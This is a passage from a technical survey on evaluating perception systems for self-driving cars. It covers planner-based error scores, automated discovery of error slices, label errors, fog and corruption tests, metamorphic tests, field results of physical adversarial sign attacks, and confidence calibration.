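The third approach is to run a planner twice, once with the real objects and once with the detector's output, and measure how much the plan changes. Philion and colleagues introduced a score of this kind, PKL. Their planner divides the road around the car into small squares and gives the probability that the car will be in each one at each moment over the next four seconds. If P is the set of probabilities with the real objects and Q the set with the detected ones, the difference at one moment is

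D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over the squares x. PKL adds up these differences over the four seconds, so a perfect detector scores 0. To simplify, suppose there are only two outcomes. With the pedestrian in the lane visible, the planner gives a 90% chance of stopping and 10% of driving on. If the detector misses her and the chances are reversed, D is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76. Missing the pedestrian on the pavement leaves the chances unchanged, so D is 0.

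Philion and colleagues showed online workers pairs of flawed detections that PKL ranked differently from the nuScenes Detection Score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size and orientation. When asked which was more dangerous, the workers agreed with PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses. Some of them evidently misunderstood the task, and untrained people's judgments are weak evidence about crashes. PKL's planner also has no route to follow, and *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) notes that the planner may be unable to determine whether to turn left or right at an intersection.

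A perception error can also bring the planner close to a different choice without changing its output. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) therefore measures changes in the costs a planner assigns to its options. In one example, phantom objects near the car changed these costs sharply, while planning KL-divergence (PKL) stayed close to zero.

More recent work shows that better detection can even lead to worse decisions. Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same detector on low-resolution and high-resolution images and compared the resulting decisions:

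V = loss with the low-resolution output − loss with the high-resolution output

The loss for their braking controller penalizes braking too little, braking unnecessarily and changing commands, so V is positive when the sharper image lowers the loss. Across several datasets and planners, 34% to 62% of the upgrades to a sharper image that changed the loss increased it. On 850 nuScenes scenes, the upgrade changed the loss in about 8% of frames and increased it in 47% of those. In one case, the sharper image revealed a real bus beside the car's path, but the software placed the bus in the path and the controller braked hard. The detectors were general-purpose models that used a single camera and had no extra training on driving, so these percentages may not apply to a commercial system.

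### Probing a planner with hypothetical objects

All these scores are computed against ground truth, which a car on the road doesn't have. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) describes a way to find where a missed object would matter before knowing whether one is there. The method places a hypothetical object at each point on a grid of the road ahead and checks whether the planner's action changes. Philion and colleagues inserted phantom objects on a grid in 2020 to map PKL's sensitivity, but the new method uses its own map during driving to decide where to look again.

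The software first scans the whole image at low resolution, and the planner chooses an action. If S is the set of detected objects and π(S) the chosen action, the sensitive places are

Z(S) = {x : π(S plus an object at x) ≠ π(S)}

The software then runs the detector at high resolution on the parts of the image that show these places. It also rechecks the objects that led to the current action, in case one of them is a phantom. If the action changes, the sensitive places change too, so the software repeats the process until there is nothing new to check.

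Their braking controller slows down when an object in the car's path requires at least 1 m/s² of braking, and brakes hard at 3.5 m/s². At 13.4 m/s on an apparently empty road, a stationary object anywhere in the car's path within the controller's 80-metre range would change the controller's action. If the car is already slowing for something, only an object within about 26 metres would change the action, which just includes our pedestrian at 25 metres. If the car is already braking hard, no additional object can change the action. The pedestrian on the pavement would not change the action in any of the three cases.

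For this type of controller, Pham Cong and colleagues proved that the method gives the same action as scanning the whole image at high resolution. The proof assumes that the detector finds the same objects in a cropped image as in the full one, and that the crops include every object in a sensitive place. Real images meet these conditions only approximately. On three datasets, the method used about a quarter of the pixels, and its actions matched those from full scans in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames. Most frames require no braking, which makes agreement easier, but the actions still matched in 95% to 96% of the frames that required braking.

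On the three datasets, the method recovered 41%, 51% and 75% of the objects that required braking but that the first scan had missed. For pedestrians and cyclists, it recovered only 24% to 45%. Probing can direct the detector to the right place, but the detector still has to recognise what is there. Across all types of object, the method found 85% to 97% of those that the full high-resolution scan could find, so most of the remaining misses were objects that the detector would also have missed in a full high-resolution scan.

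### Do these scores predict safer driving?

*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) trained 16 detectors and used each to drive a car in a simulator. Driving performance correlated strongly with mAP and even more strongly with the nuScenes Detection Score, but significantly less with planner-based scores. This is a serious objection to choosing a detector by PKL, but a weaker one to using such scores in failure analysis. A detector with fewer errors overall will usually have fewer dangerous ones too, so an ordinary score can rank detectors well without showing which of one detector's errors to fix first.

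Planner-based scores also change with the planner. Pham Cong and Luong found 79 frames in which the sharper image affected both their braking controller and a learned planner. In 40 of those frames, it helped one and harmed the other. When they used PKL to choose which fifth of the frames to upgrade, they achieved 89% of the possible improvement as judged by PKL's own planner, but only 36% when they compared the planned path with the one the recorded car took.

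Some of this dependence on the planner is legitimate, since the same mistake can be harmless in one car and fatal in another. A developer can score errors with the planner the car will use, and repeat the analysis whenever the planner changes. For comparisons between companies, a geometric score may be fairer. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) uses one that compares the predicted box with the real object as seen from the car, without using a planner, and tests that score against collision rates in simulation.

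Hand-set weights can also make a moral or engineering judgement look like a measurement. Volk and colleagues halve a detector's score for a risk of serious injury, but the crash data provide no basis for that penalty. The formula from Gamerdinger and colleagues gives more weight to missing an 80-year-old (I = 0.73) than a 40-year-old (I = 0.61). They also set C to 1 for any pedestrian within 5 or 6 metres, depending on walking speed but not on the car's speed. Our pedestrian is farther away than that, although the car would reach her in less than two seconds.

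Average precision also involves a judgement about which errors matter, because it gives every miss within a class the same weight. That choice is harder to defend than most of the alternatives. Researchers should publish their weights and check whether their conclusions hold when the weights change. Pham Cong and Luong tried 14 sets of weights on the 850 nuScenes scenes, and the share of harmful upgrades stayed between 45% and 49%.

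The hardest objection to answer is that recorded data can't show how the car would have recovered. The recorded car keeps to its original path whatever the detector reports. One phantom in the data from Kaul and colleagues lasted so long that its calculated speed loss was 200 m/s (720 km/h), far more than the speed of any car on the road. A car responding to the detector would have slowed or stopped, and the changed view might have made the phantom disappear.

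Closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions affect what it sees next, can address this. Pham Cong and colleagues ran their probing method on 155 simulated routes, three times each. It caused 3.1 unnecessary hard stops per run, compared with 4.0 for the full high-resolution scan. Preventable collisions occurred in about two runs (0.4%) with probing and five (1.1%) with the full scan, which is too few to show a difference.

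Pham Cong and Luong also checked whether an upgrade's effect on a single decision predicted its effect over the next eight seconds of simulated driving. The two effects went in the same direction in 57% of 70 cases (95% confidence interval 41% to 73%), which is consistent with chance. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their scores to pick out errors that deserve a closer look, not to certify that a car is safe.

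## Can software find the situations in which perception repeatedly fails?

Scoring each error separately shows how dangerous it was, but a developer also needs to know which errors will keep happening. An analyst can look through a few hundred pictures and spot an error slice, such as backlit speed-limit signs that a network keeps misreading. But a driving test set may contain tens of thousands of objects, so researchers have tried to automate the search.

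Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, give the usual formal definition. Let ℓ(u) be the error on an object u, for example 1 if the detector missed it and 0 if it found it. A subset S of the objects is an error slice if

(mean of ℓ over S) − (mean of ℓ over all objects) > τ

where the analyst chooses the threshold τ. The subset also needs a description that people can understand. Without that requirement, anyone could meet the condition by putting every missed object into one group, as Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, point out. The group's error rate would be 100%, and the analyst would learn nothing new.

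### A good average that hides a bad slice

Suppose a detector misses 400 of the 10,000 cyclists in a test set.

| Cyclists | Number | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |
| Partly hidden | 1,500 | 135 | 9% |
| At dusk | 1,000 | 90 | 9% |
| Partly hidden at dusk | 150 | 60 | 40% |

If τ is 10 percentage points, neither the partly hidden cyclists nor the cyclists at dusk form an error slice, because each group is only 5 points worse than average. Cyclists who are partly hidden at dusk are 36 points worse, but an analyst who checked one condition at a time would overlook them. The slice is also hard to notice in the overall miss rate, because eliminating every miss in it would only lower that rate from 4% to 3.4%.

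The error ℓ can be a plain count of misses or one of the danger-weighted scores, which an analyst could use to look for groups of dangerous errors rather than frequent ones. The methods described below mostly count misses and false positives, or measure how well the boxes overlap.

### Grouping errors that look alike

An image network turns a picture into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, before it gives an answer. Pictures that the network treats as similar have similar embeddings, so software can search for clusters among the pictures that the network got wrong. Someone then has to work out what the pictures in each cluster share.

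The early methods worked on whole pictures. Spotlight, from 2022, searched the embeddings of the network under test and left people to describe the failures it found. Domino, from the same year, used embeddings from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, and chose its descriptions from a prepared set of phrases. Both now serve mainly as baselines. Gannamaneni and colleagues ran them on about 200,000 celebrity portraits in which a classifier sometimes failed to recognise a person, often someone wearing a hat. Domino's top cluster contained 64% of the failures, too broad a group to suggest a repair. Its descriptions can also be vague. In an example from *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025), it describes a picture of a van as "van" or "delivery".

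### Why road scenes are harder than single pictures

A street image can contain dozens of objects, so it makes little sense to call the whole image right or wrong. If a detector misses 5% of objects at random, an image with 20 objects has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of containing at least one miss. Busy streets would then look like an error slice even if the detector found each object there as reliably as anywhere else. Zhang and colleagues compared evaluating whole images with evaluating individual objects on one type of failure, faces partly hidden by objects. Of their software's top ten examples, 80% were correct when it evaluated each face separately, compared with 60% when it evaluated whole images.

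Errors also depend on an object's neighbours. A bicycle may be hard to detect because a person is standing in front of it, and a tight crop around the bicycle can leave out most of the person. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines the embedding of each object with that of a region twice its size. In one example, a car detector reported a car where there were three barrels. The wider crop showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar, which probably caused the error.

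The detector produces no output for an object it misses, so the software has to crop the object out of the image using a reference box that a person drew. The search therefore only works on data that people have labelled. For a false positive, the software uses the detector's own box.

VISLIX clusters the errors, then uses a language model to query a vision-language model about the images and write an explanation for each cluster. Six engineers and researchers with experience in driver assistance tried it on PASCAL, a collection of everyday photographs, rather than on driving data. VISLIX found 13 clusters of errors for a car detector, including one at airports and one involving motorcycles. Some of its explanations were wrong. For example, it attributed a dog detector's errors to mistaking towels and pillows for parts of a dog, when the detector had more likely drawn a box around only part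 of the dog.

One engineer used the tool to build a slice of snowy scenes to find out whether snow was a problem. In that slice, precision was 0.38 and recall was 0.27. Those figures imply three correct detections, five false positives and eight misses, which are too few to conclude that snow caused the errors. The tool also starts from the errors and adds only correct detections that closely resemble them, so a slice's error rate depends partly on how close the resemblance must be.

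### Searching combinations of attributes

Software can also start with the descriptions. It tags every object with attributes such as "partly hidden: yes" and "light: dusk", calculates the error rate for every combination of tags, and lists the combinations with the highest rates. The number of combinations makes this difficult. Twenty attributes with four possible values each give 72,960 combinations of three tags.

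HiBug2 asks a GPT model to suggest attributes of the object, the background and the whole image, then tags the data with them and searches combinations of attributes. If a combination matches fewer than ten objects, the software can skip every longer combination that includes it, because adding an attribute never increases the number of matches. Together with other shortcuts, this made the search for combinations of four attributes about 510 times as fast as trying them all.

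Chen and colleagues applied HiBug2 to the cars and pedestrians in KITTI, a widely used collection of street scenes recorded from a car. They counted a combination as an error slice if the average overlap between the detector's boxes and the reference boxes was at least 0.2 below the overall average. Four detectors each had between 2,014 and 4,808 error slices. Many slices share the same objects, so each detector has far fewer separate weaknesses than slices. On average, the detectors had 86% of their worst slices in common, compared with 31% for three image classifiers. Chen and colleagues conclude that some scenes are hard for any detector. Errors in the reference boxes could also explain some of the shared slices, because a badly drawn box lowers every detector's score.

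Developers who must show that a car is safe within its operational design domain may prefer to choose the attributes themselves. Gannamaneni and colleagues used a fixed list of attributes and had CLIP tag each pedestrian. On BDD100k, a collection of driving videos, a detector failed on about 6% of pedestrians overall but on an estimated 22% in its worst reported slice, which contained 14% of the pedestrians. On Cityscapes, another driving dataset, a different network failed on 1.5% overall and an estimated 10.5% in its worst reported slice. Partial occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the descriptions of the weak slices.

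The analysis left out pedestrians who took up few pixels, partly because the tags were unreliable and partly because small pedestrians are usually farther away and less urgent. On a fast road, however, the car has time to stop only for distant pedestrians. The analysis also left out false positives, because describing them would require attributes for almost everything else on a street.

### Correcting for wrong tags

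Automatic tags are often wrong. When Gannamaneni and colleagues checked samples of 60 images by hand, they estimated that CLIP's "dark skin" tag was right 82% of the time on BDD100k but only 55% on Cityscapes. Wrong tags usually make a bad slice look less bad than it is, because they mix in objects that don't belong in it.

If the tagging errors have nothing to do with the detector's errors, the true rate can be calculated. Let e₁ be the error rate among objects tagged "partly hidden" and e₀ the rate among the others. If a share p of the "partly hidden" tags and a share q of the "not hidden" tags are right, the true error rate for partly hidden objects is

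e = (e₁q − e₀(1 − p)) / (p + q − 1)

With p = 0.6, q = 0.95, e₁ = 13.2% and e₀ = 3.85%, the true rate is 20%. If p + q is close to 1, the tag carries almost no information, so the software discards the slice.

The assumption behind the formula is doubtful for driving, because a dark or blurred figure is hard for both the detector and the tagger. The celebrity portraits came with human tags, so the corrected rates could be checked. For women wearing hats, the uncorrected error rate was 38%, the corrected rate 61% and the true rate 69%. For people in hats without beards, the correction overshot, giving 69% when the true rate was 51%. On a railway dataset, one corrected rate was 100%, and judging by the other published figures, it was probably about 110% before capping. The correction helps find weak slices but doesn't measure their error rates precisely.

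### Proposing explanations and testing them

Some failures are hard to describe with tags. The tags "bicycle" and "partly hidden" don't indicate that a person is in front of the bicycle, and no obvious tag covers a rubbish skip that looks like a lorry. GH-ESD, which Zhang and colleagues developed at Apple, uses whole phrases instead.

A language model first lists conditions likely to cause errors, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. A vision-language model describes a sample of the images, and the language model turns recurring details into more hypotheses. The vision-language model then judges whether each object fits each hypothesis. The software takes the model's raw scores for answering "yes" (a) and "no" (b) and converts them into a matching score between 0 and 1:

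c = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

For example, if a is 2 and b is 0, c is 0.88. The last step tests whether errors become more common as c rises. The software keeps objects with c above 0.5, sorts them by c, and fits a straight line to the errors in one stretch of the list after another. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2, meaning the error rate rises by more than 2 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in c.

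This test accepted the skips that look like lorries and rejected very distant cars, for which the errors followed no consistent trend. Picking the steepest of many short stretches makes it more likely that a trend will appear by chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation corrected for multiple tests, which performed about as well.

One benchmark for comparing methods covers 21 kinds of detection failure, which three experts defined, with examples marked by annotators. For each kind, precision at 10 is the share of a method's top ten examples that belong to it. GH-ESD averaged 0.73, HiBug2 0.63, and an adapted version of an older clustering method 0.28. For missed objects alone, GH-ESD scored 0.79 and HiBug2 0.72. When GH-ESD and HiBug2 used the same language model, their scores were almost equal on the top five examples (0.78 and 0.77) but further apart on the top twenty (0.66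 and 0.52).

GH-ESD also produced a much shorter list, with 102 slices against 3,666. About 74% of GH-ESD's slices were relevant to an expert-defined failure, compared with 36% for HiBug2. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also generated GH-ESD's hypotheses, rated the relevance, so the ratings may be biased towards its own wording.

Only about 31% of the benchmark's images are driving scenes, taken from KITTI. The rest are everyday photographs and pictures of faces. The benchmark also replaces every prediction outside the experts' categories with the right answer, whereas a developer's own data would contain many isolated errors that belong to no slice.

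### Telling real slices from luck

The more groups a program checks, the more of them will look bad by chance. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, eight independent tests have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁸).

Small groups make this worse. If a detector misses 4% of objects at random, a group of ten has about a 0.6% chance of containing three or more misses. Among 10,000 such groups, about 62 would have a miss rate of at least 30% even though the detector has no real weak spot. Since HiBug2 accepts groups of ten and its definition of a slice includes no significance test, some of its thousands of slices are probably due to chance. The agreement between detectors doesn't rule this out, because a group that happens to contain several difficult pictures will be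 difficult for all the detectors.

Chung and colleagues, who worked with tables such as census records, treat each slice as a hypothesis. They compare its mean error m₁ with the mean m₂ of everything outside it:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

φ = √2 (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

Here s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the errors, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples. The value of t shows whether the difference could be luck, and φ shows how large it is compared with the spread of the errors. The partly hidden cyclists at dusk have a t of about 9, too high to be luck even after 72,960 comparisons, and a φ of about 1, which is conventionally a large effect.

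*SubROC* (2025), a method for other kinds of classifier, adds a further safeguard. It searches one part of the data for slices and tests them on another. For each slice, it draws 1,000 random groups of the same size and checks how often the classifier does as badly on them. It then applies a correction that limits the share of false discoveries among the slices it accepts.

A cyclist filmed at ten frames a second for six seconds appears in 60 images, but those images are close to a single example. If some of them are used to search for failure patterns and the rest to test the patterns found, the test can confirm a pattern that holds only for that cyclist. Developers should therefore keep each drive entirely in either the search data or the test data, and count cyclists rather than images.

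### When the reference labels are wrong

A detector can also appear to fail because a labeller made a mistake. One engineer who tried VISLIX found a car that the detector had correctly reported but the labeller had overlooked. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) found that even in KITTI, at least 18% of pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. The best automatic tools for finding label errors still missed up to 66% of them.

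The same group later relabelled all of KITTI's training images, with at least 11 people judging each object, and ended up with 60% more objects. Many of the additions, however, were small or lay in areas that KITTI's makers had deliberately left unlabelled. Counting only objects at least 40 pixels high on which at least 80% of the judgements agreed, the missing labels came to 2.4% of the original number. Even so, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new labels changed the results drastically. The average precision of one detector trained on KITTI fell from 78.5 to 27.3, while that of a general-purpose detector rose from 29.2 to 39.4. The KITTI-trained detector had probably learned to ignore the kinds of object that KITTI's original labellers ignored.

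Labels for moving vehicles have a different problem because each is meant to give a position at a single instant, but a lidar takes about a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings. A car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres in that time, so a labeller who fits a box to the laser points without allowing for the movement can put it in the wrong place. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) recalculated the positions by fitting physically plausible paths to the laser points. They found errors of up to 2.5 metres in two public driving datasets, Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes, and one of their own.

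A shift of 2.5 metres along a car 4.5 metres long leaves an overlap of 0.29. With a threshold of 0.5, a perfect detection would count as both a miss and a false positive. The label errors grew with speed, so a slice-finding program could report "fast vehicles" as a weakness of the detector when the labels were at fault. Nearby vehicles were affected as much as distant ones.

Justo Miro and colleagues also added random errors of a similar size to Argoverse 2's test labels, which cut one detector's average precision from 30.5 to 26.0. That 4.5-point drop is nearly twice the detector's lead over the previous best. The experiment shows how sensitive the score is to label errors, but not how correcting the existing labels would change it. The team studied only ten recordings from each dataset, and for Argoverse 2 they chose those with the fastest traffic, so errors of 2.5 metres are unlikely to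 be typical.

Sometimes the label and the prediction differ because they follow different conventions. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) describes a Toyota Prius in Waymo's public dataset whose label is 0.4 metres wider than the car's factory width, because it includes the side mirrors. A planner would need the wider figure to steer past the car in a tight gap. Vision-language models can help check labels, and *AutoVDC* (2025) reports 39 previously unknown errors in KITTI. Without extra training, however, the models were much better at recognising a wrong label than a badly placed box.

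### Slices that are missing from the data

A search cannot confirm a weakness if the test data contain very few examples of it. There were too few cars largely hidden by trees for GH-ESD to establish whether they were a problem. A search that uses a fixed list of attributes also misses weaknesses the list doesn't cover. CLIP tagged pedestrians by age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour and blur, none of which would have singled out a person pushing a bicycle, as Elaine Herzberg was in Tempe.

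Chen and colleagues tried to predict weak slices that their validation data had not revealed. They took known slices and replaced one tag with a similar one, or asked a GPT model to suggest difficult combinations. On KITTI, one detector performed 65% below its overall level on the slices made by replacing tags and 18% below it on those GPT suggested. They still needed images of each predicted slice to check it, so for rare situations a prediction is mainly useful for deciding which images to collect. Developers can also alter existing images or simulate the missing scenes.

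### Does retraining on a slice repair it?

Three of the methods have led to better detectors. The table gives mean average precision, or average precision for a single class, as a percentage.

| Experiment | Data | Before | After ordinary retraining | After retraining on slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | KITTI, cars and pedestrians (driving) | 65.1 | 65.5 | 68.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | COCO, bicycles (everyday photographs) | 27.2 | 28.6 | 33.6 |
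| Yan and colleagues | PASCAL, people (everyday photographs) | 75.4 | 72.7 | 78.5 to 78.8 |

The KITTI experiment is the cleanest and the most relevant to driving. Chen and colleagues added about 500 images that matched the detector's worst slices, and compared the result with adding the same number of random images. They averaged five runs and tested on images not used to find the slices. The gain over random images was 2.8 points.

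The bicycle result is larger but harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues gave extra weight to bicycles partly hidden by a person and also switched to a training method designed to improve the worst-performing group. The comparison detector had neither change, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from finding the right slice. Yan and colleagues measured their gain on the same images in which they had found the slices, so it would probably be smaller on new images.

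None of these experiments tested whether a car drove more safely with the retrained network. Average performance can also improve even if the network starts failing in a new kind of situation, so developers need to repeat the search after retraining.

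## What do altered images and unfamiliar objects reveal?

If the test data contain no foggy scenes, a search for error slices can't reveal a weakness in fog. The easiest remedy is to add fog to images that people have already labelled. The pedestrians stay in the same place, so the existing bounding boxes still apply, and because the scene is otherwise unchanged, any fall in the score comes from the added fog.

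### Fog in measured doses

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made corrupted images a standard test for image classifiers in 2019 with ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with blur, noise, fog and other corruptions added at graded strengths. Researchers later extended the idea to object detection, planning and simulated driving (*GWMDriveVLA*, 2026). *DRIVE-C* (2026), for example, applies 12 corruptions to clips from a forward-facing car camera, each at five strengths from barely perceptible to severe.

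The fog usually comes from a formula. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, calculate the colour I of each point in the foggy picture as

I = Jt + A(1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

J is the point's colour in clear air, A is the colour of the fog, and t is the share of light that gets through the fog over the distance d. The density β follows from the visibility V, the distance at which contrast drops to 5%, so β = ln 20 / V, or about 3/V. A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, which weakens its echo by a factor of t². For a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, the formulas give:

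| Visibility | Contrast left for the camera | Lidar echo left |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 78% | 61% |
| 150 m | 61% | 37% |
| 50 m | 22% | 5% |

Fog droplets also reflect some of the pulse, which can create false points close to the car. Fog barely affects radar because radar wavelengths are at least 100 times the width of a droplet.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MSC-Bench*, used these three visibilities to test six detectors that combine cameras with lidar. They applied 16 kinds of corruption to nuScenes, including snow, dropped camera frames and misaligned sensors. For each kind, they calculated how much of its clean score a detector kept:

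resilience = (score at strength 1 + score at strength 2 + score at strength 3) / (3 × clean score)

Averaged over all 16 conditions, the detectors kept between 55% and 67% of their clean-data scores. The detector with the highest clean-data score kept 62%, while another that started about one point lower kept 67%. In fog, scores hardly changed at visibilities of 300 and 150 metres, then fell sharply at 50 metres. A test at a single moderate fog level would have missed that drop. The average over all conditions is less informative because it gives a rare lidar fault the same weight as snow.

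A high resilience score can also be misleading. *GWMDriveVLA* cites evidence that some planners perform almost as well on recorded nuScenes drives with their cameras blanked. The car's current speed and direction are often enough to predict what the recorded car did next, so a planner can pass a fog test by barely using the images.

Work on lidar alone shows that developers can recover some of the loss. In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), modifying the detectors raised their average precision on KITTI under a mix of six strong corruptions from 61.0 to 64.4 in one case and from 62.2 to 67.1 in another. But on a second dataset, one detector's score for pedestrians under corruption fell from an already low 4.2 to 3.9.

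### Does synthetic fog predict performance in real fog?

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) used images of real weather instead. They trained five camera detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a separate set of street scenes in bad conditions. The table shows how much mean average precision fell, as a share of the clear-weather score.

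| Condition | Test images | Fall across the five detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 490 | 0 to 3% |
| Snow | 496 | 16 to 24% |
| Rain | 1,661 | 19 to 35% |
| Night | 487 | 50 to 63% |

Average scores fell only slightly in fog, but scores for pedestrians fell by 9% to 13%. Most detectors did better on buses in fog than in clear weather, which raised the average, but the foggy pictures contained only 23 buses. The clear and foggy pictures also show different streets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fog.

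These results loosely agree with Liu and colleagues' finding that fog does little harm until it is thick. But nobody measured how thick the fog in ACDC was, so its pictures can't be matched to a synthetic fog strength. Real test sets are also small. Foggy Driving, for example, has just 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026).

*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) compares detectors trained on about 270,000 clear pictures from Waymo's public dataset with detectors trained on the same pictures with added fog. The clear-trained detectors lost a noticeable amount of accuracy in synthetic fog. However, training on synthetic fog did not improve accuracy on 1,140 pictures of real fog, which were used to test one type of detector. Its mean average precision was 6.5% after training on clear pictures, 6.3% after training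 on fog of one density, and 5.9% after training on fog of several densities.

All three scores are so low that the differences may mean little. The real pictures came from a different region, which probably lowered every version's score. Still, synthetic fog did not give the advantage that had seemed likely.

Synthetic fog that looks more realistic to people doesn't necessarily produce better detectors. In 440 side-by-side comparisons, people preferred Mohamed and Huang's synthetic fog to that of an older method 93% of the time. But after further training on real fog, detectors first trained on the new fog did no better than those first trained on the old (27.2% against 27.9%, within the variation between runs). Details that people hardly notice may affect a network more. In *SynFog* (2024), adding simulated camera noise to the synthetic fog used to train a defogging network improved later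 detection on two sets of real foggy pictures, by 2.0 and 0.8 points.

Synthetic fog is a reasonable way to look for the point at which a detector fails, but the resulting score isn't a reliable estimate of how often the detector will fail in real fog.

### Changes that shouldn't matter

A corruption test needs the right answers, and for some outputs there isn't a single right answer. Several steering angles may be safe on the same bend. A metamorphic test avoids this problem by comparing the system with itself. The tester runs it on a scene x, makes a change that should be harmless to get x′, runs it again, and checks that

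|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ θ

where f is the output and θ the tolerance. DeepTest brought this method to driving networks in 2018, using changes in lighting and weather, as *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes.

Newer tests use image generators to alter the scenes. One rule in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) changes the weather to snow but keeps the lane's direction and angle the same. *AutoMT* (2025) can add an object to a single frame and use a video model trained on driving footage to continue the scene, so the object doesn't flicker between frames.

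The tolerance should depend on how the error would affect the car's path. If light rain shifts the planned heading by 1 degree, the car will be 0.4 metres off its original path after 25 metres, which it can probably correct. A shift of 5 degrees would put it 2.2 metres off, quite possibly in the next lane.

It is hard to decide which changes to an image shouldn't affect driving. Light rain shouldn't alter the steering, but a careful driver might slow down, so a rule that required the same speed would penalise good driving. The software that adds the rain can also paint over a lane marking. Someone therefore has to check the altered images before counting a violation of the rule as a failure.

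A network can pass the test by being consistently wrong, for example if it misses a pedestrian in dry weather and misses her again in the rain. The number of violations also doesn't measure how often the network would fail on the road, because the tester chose which scenes to alter and how.

### Attacks that work in the laboratory

An adversarial change is one made deliberately to cause an error. Security researchers have reported printed patterns that stop networks from detecting traffic signs, with high success rates on research models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in February 2025, reports tests of such attacks on cars that people can buy.

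Researchers reproduced three published attacks, which succeeded between 60% and 99% of the time on research models. They then drove four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years past altered stop signs and speed-limit signs, testing 30 combinations of attack, sign and car three times each. Two combinations worked every time and the other 28 never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.7%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when an attack designed on one model was tried on another.

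One likely reason is that a carmaker's network differs from the research models on which the attackers designed their patterns. Wang and colleagues also showed each of the four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars had kept the sign in memory and responded as if it were still there.

With such a memory, an attack that hides a sign has to succeed every time the car could detect it. If it succeeds with probability q at each of k independent moments, its overall chance is

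P(sign stays hidden) = qᵏ

An attack with a 90% chance of success at each of ten moments has only a 35% chance of succeeding at all ten. When Wang and colleagues accounted for the car's memory, success rates of roughly 50% to 90% for some earlier attacks fell to 6.6% or less. The same memory makes it easier to fool the car with a fake sign, which has to work only once. A fake sign with a 10% chance of success at each of ten moments has a 65% chance of working at least once.

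But memory can't explain all of their road results. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks tried on it, and both successful attacks were on a car that had memory. Other differences between the networks probably mattered more in these tests.

The tests took place in sunshine at 5 mph and measured what the car displayed to the driver, not how it drove. Three failures in a row are weak evidence about any single combination, since an attack that works half the time would still fail three times in a row one time in eight. The 28 failures together are more convincing, and they show that an attack's success rate on a research model is a poor guide to whether it will work on a car. They don't show that the cars are secure, because an attacker might design a pattern for one particular product.

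### What confidence scores leave out

If a network were less confident when it was likely to be wrong, the car could slow down or ask for help. Engineers call a detector calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 1,000 boxes with a confidence of 0.9, for instance, about 900 should be correct. To measure the mismatch, they sort the boxes into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

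ECE = Σ (n / N) × |share correct − average confidence|

where n is the number of boxes in a group, N is the total number of boxes, and the sum runs over the groups.

Even perfect calibration wouldn't show which boxes are wrong. In the example, 100 of the 1,000 boxes are errors, but all 1,000 have a confidence of 0.9. The measure also leaves out any object the detector missed, because an object without a box has no confidence score.

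The weather results from Mahin and colleagues illustrate the second problem. Between clear daylight and night, one medium-sized detector's calibration error improved slightly, from 0.020 to 0.014, but the share of pedestrians it found dropped from 54% to 32%. An engineer who watched only the calibration error would have concluded that the detector coped well with darkness. Another detector's calibration error rose from 0.44 to 0.58, which would at least have alerted the engineer to a problem.

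*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* examines a partial remedy, setting a different confidence threshold for each kind of weather. A lower threshold at night can recover some missed objects, but it also produces more false positives. It can only recover objects to which the detector assigned some confidence.

### Objects that belong to no known class

A classifier normally has to choose from a fixed list of classes. It gives each class k a raw score zₖ and converts these into probabilities:

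pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

The network's probabilities across its labels add up to 1 for any image, so it still gives a mattress on the motorway a label such as "car" or "road". An out-of-distribution score is meant to show that none of the labels fits. A simple version flags an object if its highest raw score is low. Another runs several separately trained networks and flags the places where they disagree.

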